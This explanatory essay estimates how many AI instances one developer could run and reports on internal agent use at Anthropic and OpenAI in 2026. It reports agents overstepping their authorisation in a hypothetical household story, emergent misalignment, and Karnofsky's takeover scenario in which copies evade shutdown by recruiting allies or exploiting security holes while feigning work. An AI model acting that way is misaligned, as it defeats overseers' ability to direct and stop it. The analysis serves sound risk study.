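# Large populations of AI instances running inside one developer

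## What an AI instance is, and what escape, replication and proliferation mean

An AI company that has trained a model can run many copies at once on computers it owns or rents, and can have them do its AI research. The more familiar worry about AI systems that multiply is that a model escapes its developer's control and spreads from computer to computer. A population inside a company could match an escaped one in size, speed and coordination without having to steal its weights, find computers, earn money or hide. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research non-profit, studies the case in which a company runs thousands or even millions of copies as its researchers. Whether people would remain in control of them depends a good deal on what "copy", "proliferation" and "control" mean, and writers on AI use all three words loosely.

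### Weights, training and inference

Today's leading models are neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. The weights are the numbers that record those strengths, billions of them in a large model, and they hold what the model has learned. Training sets the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes two main stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights in response to its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators, chips (commonly GPUs or Google's TPUs) that do many simple calculations at once. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising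 bad ones. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Inference is running a model after training. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe the steps in *Where is the Mind?*, a philosophical paper on which part of a language model could count as a mind. The software cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The weights in the model's layers transform these lists, and the model then outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again, so each new token takes another pass through the same weights.

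This loop reads the weights without changing them, so any number of sessions can use the same weights at once. When one group of chips can't serve enough sessions, the company loads the file onto another group. The company pays for training once, and each further session needs only time on an accelerator. That time is still significant, since reasoning systems, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, need much more computing per question than older models did. The supply of chips limits the number of copies, but a developer that has just trained a large model usually has many chips.

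### What counts as one copy

An instance, or copy, is one running session of a model. One chip can process many conversations in parallel, and one conversation can move between chips, so instances and machines don't match one-to-one. Beckmann and Butlin use an example from the philosopher David Chalmers in which one step of a conversation runs in New York, the next in Texas and another in California. They therefore distinguish the model (the architecture and the weights), the physical instance (a chip running the model) and the virtual instance (the model in a single conversation, whichever chips run it). A company that enlarges its AI workforce without buying hardware is adding virtual instances.

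*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving running AI systems something like serial numbers. It defines an instance by a user and a context window, the text the model can draw on during the session. This definition is finer-grained than everyday usage, because asking a chatbot to regenerate its last answer creates a new instance.

An agent is an instance that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Its extra ability comes largely from ordinary software wrapped around the model. The model writes a command as text, the software runs it and adds the result to the context window, and the model uses that result to write the next command. The available commands may include one that starts another agent.

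*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes an agent that starts seventeen copies of itself to look into a household's slow internet connection, and argues that whether this is one agent or eighteen depends on the purpose of the count. A court that wants to find the person answerable for an action has to trace each instance to a human being. If the court wants to deter the AI itself, it has to identify units with stable goals of their own. These units need not match individual instances, because a whole cluster may pursue one goal, or its members may work against each other. Similar care is needed in counting a company's research workforce, since ten thousand instances may do the work of ten thousand workers without providing ten thousand independent judgements.

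### What copies share and what they do not

All instances of a model start with the same knowledge, skills, weaknesses and dispositions, because these are stored in the weights. Beckmann and Butlin discuss emergent misalignment, the finding that a model trained further on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can begin to behave maliciously in contexts unrelated to code. Every instance that runs on the altered weights inherits this tendency, so a flaw in the weights affects the developer's entire AI workforce.

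Copies with the same weights behave very differently in different contexts, which is one of Chalmers's reasons for denying that the model itself is the individual one talks to. Two sessions with identical instructions also diverge, because the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A flaw that copies share is best thought of as a tendency, and whether it shows in a given session depends on that session's context.

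Copies do not share that context. As the model processes each token, it stores numbers that it uses later in the conversation. Each session has its own store, which other sessions cannot read, even on the same chip. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Llama 3 70B, a model with about 70 billion weights, draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions to predict the token after the 101st. Each link carries 128 numbers, for a total of roughly eight million, about a ten-thousandth of the number of weights. The store grows with every token. A copy that has spent six hours finding out why an experiment failed has therefore learned something the other copies have not. Chan and colleagues describe instances as causally independent unless they interact or affect something they share, such as one user's bank account.

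Agents can easily interact, though. An agent can send another a message, or write its findings to a shared folder, where any agent that opens the file gets them into its own context window. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes one such arrangement in a document on how it wants Claude to behave. One instance of Claude may act as an orchestrator, which splits up a job and sends instructions to subagents. The orchestrator has the role toward each subagent that a human customer would otherwise have. What the subagents send back counts as information, and the orchestrator has no duty to follow any instructions in it. According to Arbel and colleagues, the maker of Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights are public, advertises swarms of up to 100 sub-agents.

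A developer can also skip the messages and start a new session from the full context of an existing one, which no human team can do. The two sessions have the same context up to that point and separate contexts afterwards. Messages remain the usual method, though each one takes up room in the context of every copy that reads it and adds computing time.

### Escape and replication

Escape means that a model's weights come to run on hardware its developer does not control. Replication means that a model starts more running copies of itself, on any hardware. Either can happen without the other.

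Suppose a company gives an agent 500 files to check, and the agent starts four more sessions on the company's servers, gives each of them 100 files and keeps 100. This is replication without escape, because there are now five instances instead of one but the weights are still on the company's servers. If an intruder instead copies the weights to a rented server abroad and opens a single session there, that is escape without replication, because the model has not started any sessions itself but the company cannot switch off the one the intruder opened.

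The defences differ accordingly. Better locks on the file that holds the weights would hinder the intruder and do nothing about the four helpers; a cap on how many sessions an agent may open does the reverse. (Escape is also a useful word only where the developer keeps the weights to itself. A developer that publishes them has put the model on other people's hardware on purpose.)

### Three things that people call proliferation

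The word proliferation inherits its alarming sound from nuclear weapons, where more bombs, more states with bombs and a greater chance of losing track of one tend to go together. For AI models they separate easily:

- More running copies. A developer opens ten thousand further sessions of a model on its own accelerators.
- More holders of the weights. A developer puts the weights on a public website, and thousands of firms and hobbyists download them to run as they please.
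- Copies beyond human control. A group of sessions goes on working after its operators have tried to shut it down.

The number of holders of a model's weights can rise while no copies are running, because the weights can sit unused on a disk. This spread is hard to undo, since, as Bengio and colleagues point out, a developer cannot recall weights once it has released them. The last item does not require a large number of sessions, and three on one machine would be enough.

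Abilities can also spread without anyone copying the weights. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and some researchers have produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 such examples. Because the method needs a stronger model to learn from, it cannot advance the frontier, but it can pass a closed model's skills to people who never had its weights.

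### Four questions about control

Copies beyond human control matter most, but "control" is the least settled of these terms. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a review for policymakers, found no definition of loss of control that was agreed on widely enough to use. The International AI Safety Report has a demanding definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) counts control as lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines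 control as people's ability to set goals and reliably reach them. Under this definition, people can lose some control to systems far below superhuman intelligence.

These definitions can give opposite verdicts on the same population. Imagine a thousand agents whose work the staff no longer follow, running in a data centre where the staff can still cut the power. By the International AI Safety Report's standard nothing is lost, while by the developer-centred one control has already gone. It is more useful to ask four plainer questions of any population:

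1. Do the people responsible know of it?
2. Did they authorise it?
3. Can they direct what it does?
4. Can they stop it?

Arbel and colleagues' story of a household with slow internet, set in 2030, shows how the answers differ. A phone app offers to improve the connection, and the householder taps "yes". Twenty minutes later, the home assistant announces a possible improvement of 60% and offers the technical details, which the householder declines. Three months later, two FBI agents come to the door because the home network has been using nearby access points, including one that belongs to a defence contractor.

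The householder knew about the app, but not about the seventeen copies or the other companies' models they consulted. The authorisation covered a faster connection, but surely not a contractor's network. The householder could have directed the work when offered details, but passed up the chance, as most people would. Closing the app during those twenty minutes might have stopped the agents, but some of them had ceased to exist long before it mattered.

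A company's own population starts from a better position because it is sanctioned, meaning that the people responsible knowingly started or allowed it. That answers the first two questions and leaves the other two open. A population gets harder to direct as it grows. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* distinguishes explicit, intention-based and delegated control. Under explicit control, a system follows direct orders. Under intention-based control, it works out what people probably want from a command. Under delegated control, it acts without waiting for a command, based on its estimate of what people would approve. A research manager can give explicit orders to a handful of agents, but with thousands, most of the direction has to be delegated, and the quality of that direction then depends on dispositions that every copy shares.

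Stopping looks simpler, since the company owns the accelerators. Staff can end the sessions or cut off their computing power, provided they can find them all and are willing to lose the work. They can also tell the agents to stop, but this relies on the model to comply. Anthropic wants Claude to comply with a genuine request from the company to stop, because it considers doing nothing rarely harmful, and to voice any disagreement without undermining the request. But the document that says this covers the models Anthropic deploys to customers, and a company's internal agents may be working under different instructions.

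A sanctioned population inside a company means more running copies, but no new holders of the weights, which stay with the developer. Whether it also means copies beyond human control is less clear, because the company's permission does not guarantee that its staff can direct or stop the population. An unauthorised population, which the evaluation organisation METR calls a "rogue deployment" in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), breaks a rule that monitoring can be set to enforce. But a sanctioned population that its managers can no longer control may not break any rule, and outsiders are poorly placed to notice it. Bengio and colleagues list the systems that AI companies use only internally among those about which the public and policymakers know least.

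## The estimate that one company could run hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky made the best-known argument for a very large population in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He argued that AI systems could overpower humanity without being smarter than people if there were enough of them and they worked together. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level system will already have the hardware to run an enormous number of copies.

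### Karnofsky's division

Karnofsky took his framework from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computation it would take to train and run an AI system that can do what a person can. He assumed that training takes 10^30 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second.

Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the computing power used to train the model could run roughly 320 million copies for a year each, which Karnofsky rounds to 300 million. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

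The arithmetic is right, but the inputs are guesses. Karnofsky chose them to fit a world in which human-level AI arrives around 2036, which is early by the standards of Cotra's report. He assumes a running cost a tenth of her central estimate and a training run ten times larger than the one she expected to be affordable by then. He says her central estimates would give an even bigger population, but later. He also calls her framework a bounding exercise, not a prediction that human-level AI will come from one giant training run.

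"Copies for a year" measures an amount of work, and the number of copies running at once depends on how long training took. If the developer trained the model in 100 days, the same machines could run more than a billion copies at once for the next 100 days.

The estimate depends on the ratio between the computing used to train a model and the computing needed to run it. If human-level AI needs a training run a hundred times smaller but ten times as much computing to run, the estimate falls from 300 million copies to 300,000. This could happen if developers get more of a model's ability from long reasoning at the time of use. Actual training runs are still far below 10^30 FLOP. In an undated summary of its findings, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Using Karnofsky's figure for the computing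 needed to run one copy, that much computing would run about 160,000 copies for a year.

Karnofsky thinks a large population of copies would find a way to keep running if people tried to unplug the servers. He suggests they might recruit human allies to rent servers elsewhere, or exploit security holes to appear to be hard at work for the company while using its server farm as their own headquarters. The second route requires no escape, but it depends on the security holes and on the copies cooperating with one another, and a population of 300 million guarantees neither.

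### Counting copies from real hardware

There is now enough data on real chips to count copies more directly:

copies = accelerators × share used for inference × tokens per second each accelerator serves ÷ tokens per second per copy

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from 2025, estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips and used about 44% of it for inference. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips (the GB200 and GB300) do roughly two and a half times as much 8-bit arithmetic per second as an H100. If all of that computing power had come from Blackwell chips, OpenAI would have had about 440,000 of them and used about 194,000 for inference.

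The speed of each chip comes from Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), which estimates how fast the world's 3.4 million Blackwell chips could serve Kimi K2.6, an openly available model with a trillion weights. Epoch AI adjusted its calculation to fit 111 measured test runs. When each request has 25,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, which is typical of coding agents, the chips together produce about 6 billion tokens per second, or about 1,760 each. The estimate requires every user to get at least 35 tokens per second.

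So 194,000 chips × 1,760 tokens ÷ 35 tokens gives about 10 million copies. Running that many would take all of OpenAI's inference hardware, leaving none for ChatGPT users. Any agents the company used for its own research would be part of that total, and the experiments they designed would need hardware too.

A different method, based on a benchmark, leads to a similar estimate. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays recorded coding sessions and adds agents until the responses become too slow. NVIDIA reports 57.5 simultaneous agents per GB300 chip for the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, at a target of 30 tokens per second. At that rate, 194,000 chips would run about 11 million agents. The match is partly luck, because the models differ and the benchmark's agents spend some of their time waiting for commands to finish.

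### How a server runs many sessions at once

The third input in the formula, tokens per second per chip, varies with how many sessions share the hardware and how much text each one holds.

In compressed form, a trillion weights take up about 500 gigabytes. To produce a token, the chips have to move the weights from memory to the units that do the arithmetic. A rack of 72 GB200 chips needs just under a millisecond for this, whether one session or a thousand are waiting for their next token. Servers therefore work in batches, loading the weights once to compute the next token for many sessions.

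Epoch AI calculates this for requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Moving data takes 869 milliseconds plus half a millisecond for each session in the batch, while the arithmetic takes 1.5 milliseconds per session. The two can overlap, so the slower one determines the total time.

A single session on the rack would get about 1,150 tokens per second. With 870 sessions, each would still get about 770, and the rack's total output would be nearly 600 times higher. Up to that point, each extra copy slows the others very little. Beyond it, the rack's arithmetic speed is the limit, and the total stays at about 670,000 tokens per second, so doubling the number of sessions halves the speed of each. Real racks are slower than this idealised one, and Epoch AI's adjusted total is about 400,000 tokens per second. That would support 11,000 sessions at 35 tokens per second or 4,000 at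 100.

The formula's division holds only on the side of that threshold where many copies share each rack. To run very fast copies, a company has to leave much of its racks' capacity unused, and the number of copies then falls by a much larger factor than their speed rises.

Memory also limits the number of sessions, because each one needs its own store of data, called the KV cache. For Kimi K2.6, a session of 8,000 tokens needs about 280 megabytes, and one of 128,000 tokens needs about 4.5 gigabytes. The GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory, which, after the weights are loaded, has room for about 46,000 of the short sessions or 2,900 of the long ones.

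Reading the store limits the rack even more than holding it does. The chips normally reread the session's whole store for each new token. With 128,000 tokens per session, the rack's memory could deliver enough data for at most about 130,000 tokens per second, a fifth of the total for short sessions.

Agents typically run long sessions. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models. More than 85% of the tokens agents used there came from cached prompts, meaning text the model had already processed. Reusing the cache saves most of the arithmetic, but the cache takes up memory. Even while an agent waits for a test to finish and does no arithmetic, its cache stays in memory unless the server moves it somewhere slower.

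### Which inputs matter most

The table starts from the 10 million copies above and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Starting value | Changed to | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators (in H100s) | 1.1 million | 0.8 to 1.4 million | 7 to 12 million |
| Share used for inference | 44% | 20% to 90% | 4 to 20 million |
| Speed per copy (tokens per second) | 35 | 100 to 10 | 3 to 34 million |
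| Text per request (tokens) | 25,000 | 128,000 to 8,000 | 0.8 to 33 million |

Varying the number of accelerators across Epoch AI's 90% interval for how many OpenAI has barely changes the estimate, but varying the length of the text changes it about fortyfold. The low end is probably too low, because Epoch AI's model processes each request from scratch, and a server that reuses its caches would be more efficient.

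The type of chip matters about as much. NVIDIA puts the older H200 at 1.4 agents per chip, against 57.5 for the GB300. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so OpenAI's inference share would run fewer than 700,000 agents if it were all H200s, compared with 11 million on GB300s with the same nominal computing power. Some of that gap may come from tuning. Artificial Analysis notes that NVIDIA submitted its own configuration for the GB300, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 itself and thinks the H200 may have more room to improve.

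Epoch AI's own index of agent capacity shows a smaller jump, rating a GB300 at eight times an H200, according to the Russian trade-press article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The article also reports that a check with the model Kimi K3 reached only about half the predicted throughput. With newer chips, the world's capacity for running agents still grew 4.6 times in a year, while its capacity for arithmetic grew 2.6 times, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. "H100-equivalents", the usual unit for a company's computing power, are therefore a poor guide to how many agents it can run.

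The number of copies also depends on the model. OpenAI charges 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5 as Kimi K2.6 costs. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's price is about twice what GPT-5.5 costs to serve and that Kimi's price is close to cost, which would make GPT-5.5 nearly four times as expensive to run. On that guess, the 10 million copies would fall to about 2.6 million with GPT-5.5. The smaller number applies to a developer that wants its best model to do its research.

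### Later estimates

Several forecasters have repeated Karnofsky's step with other numbers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the hardware of 2027 could run the equivalent of about 100 million human researchers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the resources used to train a model could run "millions of instances of it", each at 10 to 100 times human speed (quoted in *Counting AGIs*). AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power and mostly specialised inference chips. If speed and number were interchangeable, that would equal 50 million copies at human speed.

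The most recent estimate starts from memory chips, whose supply limits how many accelerators the industry can make. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027, converted them into an equivalent number of GB300s, and multiplied by the number of agents each GB300 can run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million simultaneous agents using today's most capable models. The same chips could support about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, which needs less hardware per agent.

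These totals cover all the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of global AI computing in 2025, an average of about 7–10% each. A similar share of the 2025–2027 chips would give one developer about 2 to 17 million frontier agents. That is well short of Karnofsky's 300 million, though Epoch AI says in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that the leading companies may take a much larger share within a few years.

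The hardware that one company can expect to have by the end of 2027 is enough to run millions of copies of a frontier model, or perhaps hundreds of millions of copies of a model that needs less compute. Aschenbrenner's figure of 100 million is feasible with the less demanding model, though that many copies would not necessarily be equivalent to 100 million researchers.

### From copies to human equivalents

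Consider one session that runs day and night at 35 tokens per second. It produces about 3 million tokens a day. How many workers is that? There are at least three ways to answer:

- By hours alone, it is about four. Li and Bye convert their agents this way: a week has 168 hours, and a full-time employee works about 40 of them. Their 33 to 171 million agents become 140 to 700 million full-time workers.
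- By thinking speed, it is about 13. Epoch AI assumes that people think at about 380 words per minute, which makes 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day.
- By tasks completed, it is somewhere between 0.4 and 4. Epoch AI looked at software tasks that METR had timed with human programmers. GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, so a person's working day corresponds to between 0.8 and 8 million tokens.

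Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's digital workforce depends heavily on how tokens are converted into workers. Epoch AI puts the company's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day, based on its hardware and reported message counts. That output equals about 80 million workers when converted by thinking speed, and between 2.4 and 24 million when converted by METR's tasks, so the highest figure is about thirty times the lowest. Epoch AI combines the two methods into a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

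The older method, which divides computing power by an estimate of what the human brain needs, gives only about 100,000 workers for the same hardware. (Epoch AI says this is around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million is only about 60 or 70 times 100,000.) Karnofsky's figure for the computing power needed to run one copy is a tenth of the figure for the brain, so using it would give about a million workers.

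The conversion by tasks seems the most useful of the three, because it measures finished work. It is also the narrowest, because it relies on software tasks that GPT-5 could do. Epoch AI says the conversion rate varies a great deal between kinds of work. GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking would take, but it can't do some other jobs with any amount of computing. For those jobs, any number of copies is equivalent to zero humans.

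Epoch AI's 7 million and Karnofsky's 300 million are hard to compare. Karnofsky assumed a system that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, so each copy counted as a person by definition. Epoch AI's digital workers are equivalent to people only on the tasks that current models can do, so the company running them couldn't use them to replace 7 million employees. Epoch AI expects the calculation to mean more as models take over a wider range of tasks.

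Speed also isn't interchangeable with the number of copies. A copy that works ten times as fast as a person finishes a long chain of reasoning in a tenth of the time, but ten copies at human speed can do that only if the reasoning splits into ten parts that they can work on at once.

Unreliability lowers the count further, and none of the three conversions fully measures it. If nobody corrects its mistakes, an agent that gets each one-hour step of a project right 90% of the time will complete ten steps in a row without an error only about 35% of the time. Human researchers also make mistakes, but they usually notice more of them along the way, and their managers generally know whose work to double-check. Someone has to find the agents' errors, and this takes more human work as the number of copies grows, unless other copies do the checking.

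Epoch AI estimates that the frontier AI companies employ around 10,000 people in total, not all of them researchers. With 7 million digital workers, there would be 700 for each employee. Even if every employee did nothing but check output, they would have less than a minute a day for each digital worker.

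## The AI agents working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have the hardware to run millions of agents, but the figures they have published show that they use far fewer for their own research. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents at any given time were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to *AI is now building AI*, Raj's article about an Anthropic post on measuring the pace of AI development. OpenAI published its own figures in *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026. Nearly all of these figures come from the company they describe, and in several cases the company's own models did the measuring.

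### How many agents there are

Anthropic's count covers one platform, so the true total is probably higher. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) put the company's staff at 3,000 in December 2025. With 30,000 agents, that would make ten per employee, or somewhat fewer if the company has grown since. Running day and night, 30,000 agents would work 720,000 hours a day, about 30 times as many as 3,000 people working eight hours each.

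OpenAI measures running time instead. In mid-August, agents ran for about 25 hours (3.1 eight-hour days) for every eight-hour day that a person in its research organisation worked. That is roughly one agent running round the clock for each person. Before June, the agents' total running time was lower than the staff's working time. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure, and its data leave out some agent use.

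Usage varies widely around the average. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000. Some people run four or more agents at once, including subagents that their agents start.

### What it means for Claude to "lead"

Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research Claude leads. Its prototype R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in the work, to AL5, where AI does it with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task while a person directs it closely. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* adds that an AL5 system would identify the problem itself, work out a solution, and test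 and deploy it.

By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so about two thirds of it was at AL3. Anthropic says no area it measured had reached AL5.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes an episode that would probably count as AL4. A routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days. At AL5, Claude would have noticed the crashes and rolled out the fix without the engineer.

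Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, as it acknowledges in its September post, and based them on Slack messages and other internal records. Outsiders can't tell whether human raters would have put the same work at AL3. The rise is probably more reliable than the level, since a rater with a constant bias would still detect a change. But a threshold can exaggerate change. If much of the work was just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement would have moved a lot of it up to AL4.

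An older survey is another reason for caution about the level. In August 2025, 132 Anthropic engineers told the company they could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks to Claude, mainly tedious ones, but the index puts the share that Claude led six months later at under 1%. Small chores may hardly count in the index, or engineers may use "fully delegate" more loosely than the raters use "lead".

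### Eight times as much code

Claude's share of the code written at Anthropic is much higher than its share of leading the work. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic considers the 80% conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and because the remaining code includes some generated by other software. When an engineer dictates every step and Claude only types the code, that code counts toward the 80% but the work doesn't count toward the 26% that Claude leads.

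Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

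METR (2026) worked out in a July note what eight times as much code would mean for a researcher's whole output. Suppose the researcher used to spend half their time coding and AI doesn't help with the other half. A standard formula from economics, called Cobb-Douglas, raises the increase in code to the power of coding's share of the time:

gain in output = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Other assumptions about how far code can substitute for other work give estimates of 2.75 to 2.91. If AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, the range falls to 2.33 to 2.66. The gain would be larger if AI also helped with reading, planning or analysis, and smaller if a line of code does less in 2026 than in 2024, which is likely if AI writes wordier code.

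Estimates of speed can also mislead because people take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that would otherwise not have been worth doing, as METR (2026) pointed out in its work on a survey of AI use. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer overseeing it estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic says this work would not have happened otherwise, so it is worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time on things it had already decided to do. The March poll tried to avoid this problem by asking only about the kinds of projects that staff would have worked on anyway.

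### What people still have to do

In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and it says it has now succeeded. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

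OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes of tasks that researchers gave agents and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but someone intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours. This is consistent with OpenAI's definition, which includes human direction, but few managers would leave an intern alone for three days if the intern usually needed help with one day's work.

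Anthropic reports a 76% success rate on its most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Its definition of success is stricter than OpenAI's in one respect, because a session counts only if Claude clearly did the job without needing correction. But another instance of Claude judged the sessions, and the tasks differ from OpenAI's, so the two companies' results can't be ranked.

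Agents do best when someone else has set the goal and the results are easy to score. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3× in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×. The speedup depends heavily on how slow the starting code is, so Anthropic advises against reading it as a gain in real training. Agents have also run a safety research project from hypothesis to result, though people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

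Choosing what to do next is harder to score. Anthropic took 129 moments from its researchers' sessions with Claude in early 2026 when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the model's suggestion with what the researcher had done. It preferred the suggestion from Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview 64% of the time. These moments favour the models, because Anthropic picked them for the researcher's mistake. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A researcher in the middle of a session doesn't know which kind of moment it is, so these results are a weak argument for letting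 Claude decide.

At OpenAI, agents do more of every kind of research work than they did in January, including monitoring experiments and giving technical help. Fewer researchers now come to other teams' office hours for help fixing their experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. High-level planning remains a tiny fraction of the text that agents produce, though this probably understates their influence on plans, since a plan is much shorter than the code that carries it out. OpenAI says that people still set research priorities, judge results and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

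### Whether research has sped up

More code and more experiments don't necessarily lead to better models sooner. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but they also had many more chips.

Anthropic's early evidence that its models were not close to automating AI research was thin. In a February 2026 risk report, it made this claim about Claude Opus 4.6, relying mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several problems with the survey. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same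 answer as someone who put it at zero. Anthropic also told staff in the survey that it would use the results to rule a safety level in or out.

Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they had meant, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected in the original version of its review that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

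METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but for other reasons. Its own tests supported this, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model substantially automating any risky field of science. METR also disputed the idea that risk stays low until AI can do the whole job. If AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people set only the overall direction, progress could still speed up enormously. OpenAI and Anthropic say they are moving towards roughly this division of labour.

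By September, the question was the size of the speed-up. Anthropic estimated that it was at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document of test results published with the model, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR then examined the question from inside the company, with about 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviews with staff, and published its conclusions on 5 November. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimates Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a wide range of about 1.3 to 3 times. The company made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

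METR ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and thinks AI's help accounts for most of the acceleration. This is weaker than claiming that AI has doubled the pace. If the pace doubled and AI caused just over half of the increase, AI alone would have made research about 1.5 times as fast.

The acceleration may also be limited to tasks that software or a language model can grade. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gain look bigger. Outsiders can do little to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic says it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that they make METR's work harder to check, in a statement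 carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

The estimated gains are smaller for measures closer to model progress. Engineers merge eight times as much code, staff think they produce four times as much, and models improve about twice as fast. These figures come from different months and different groups of people, but one would expect this pattern if code is only one ingredient of research.

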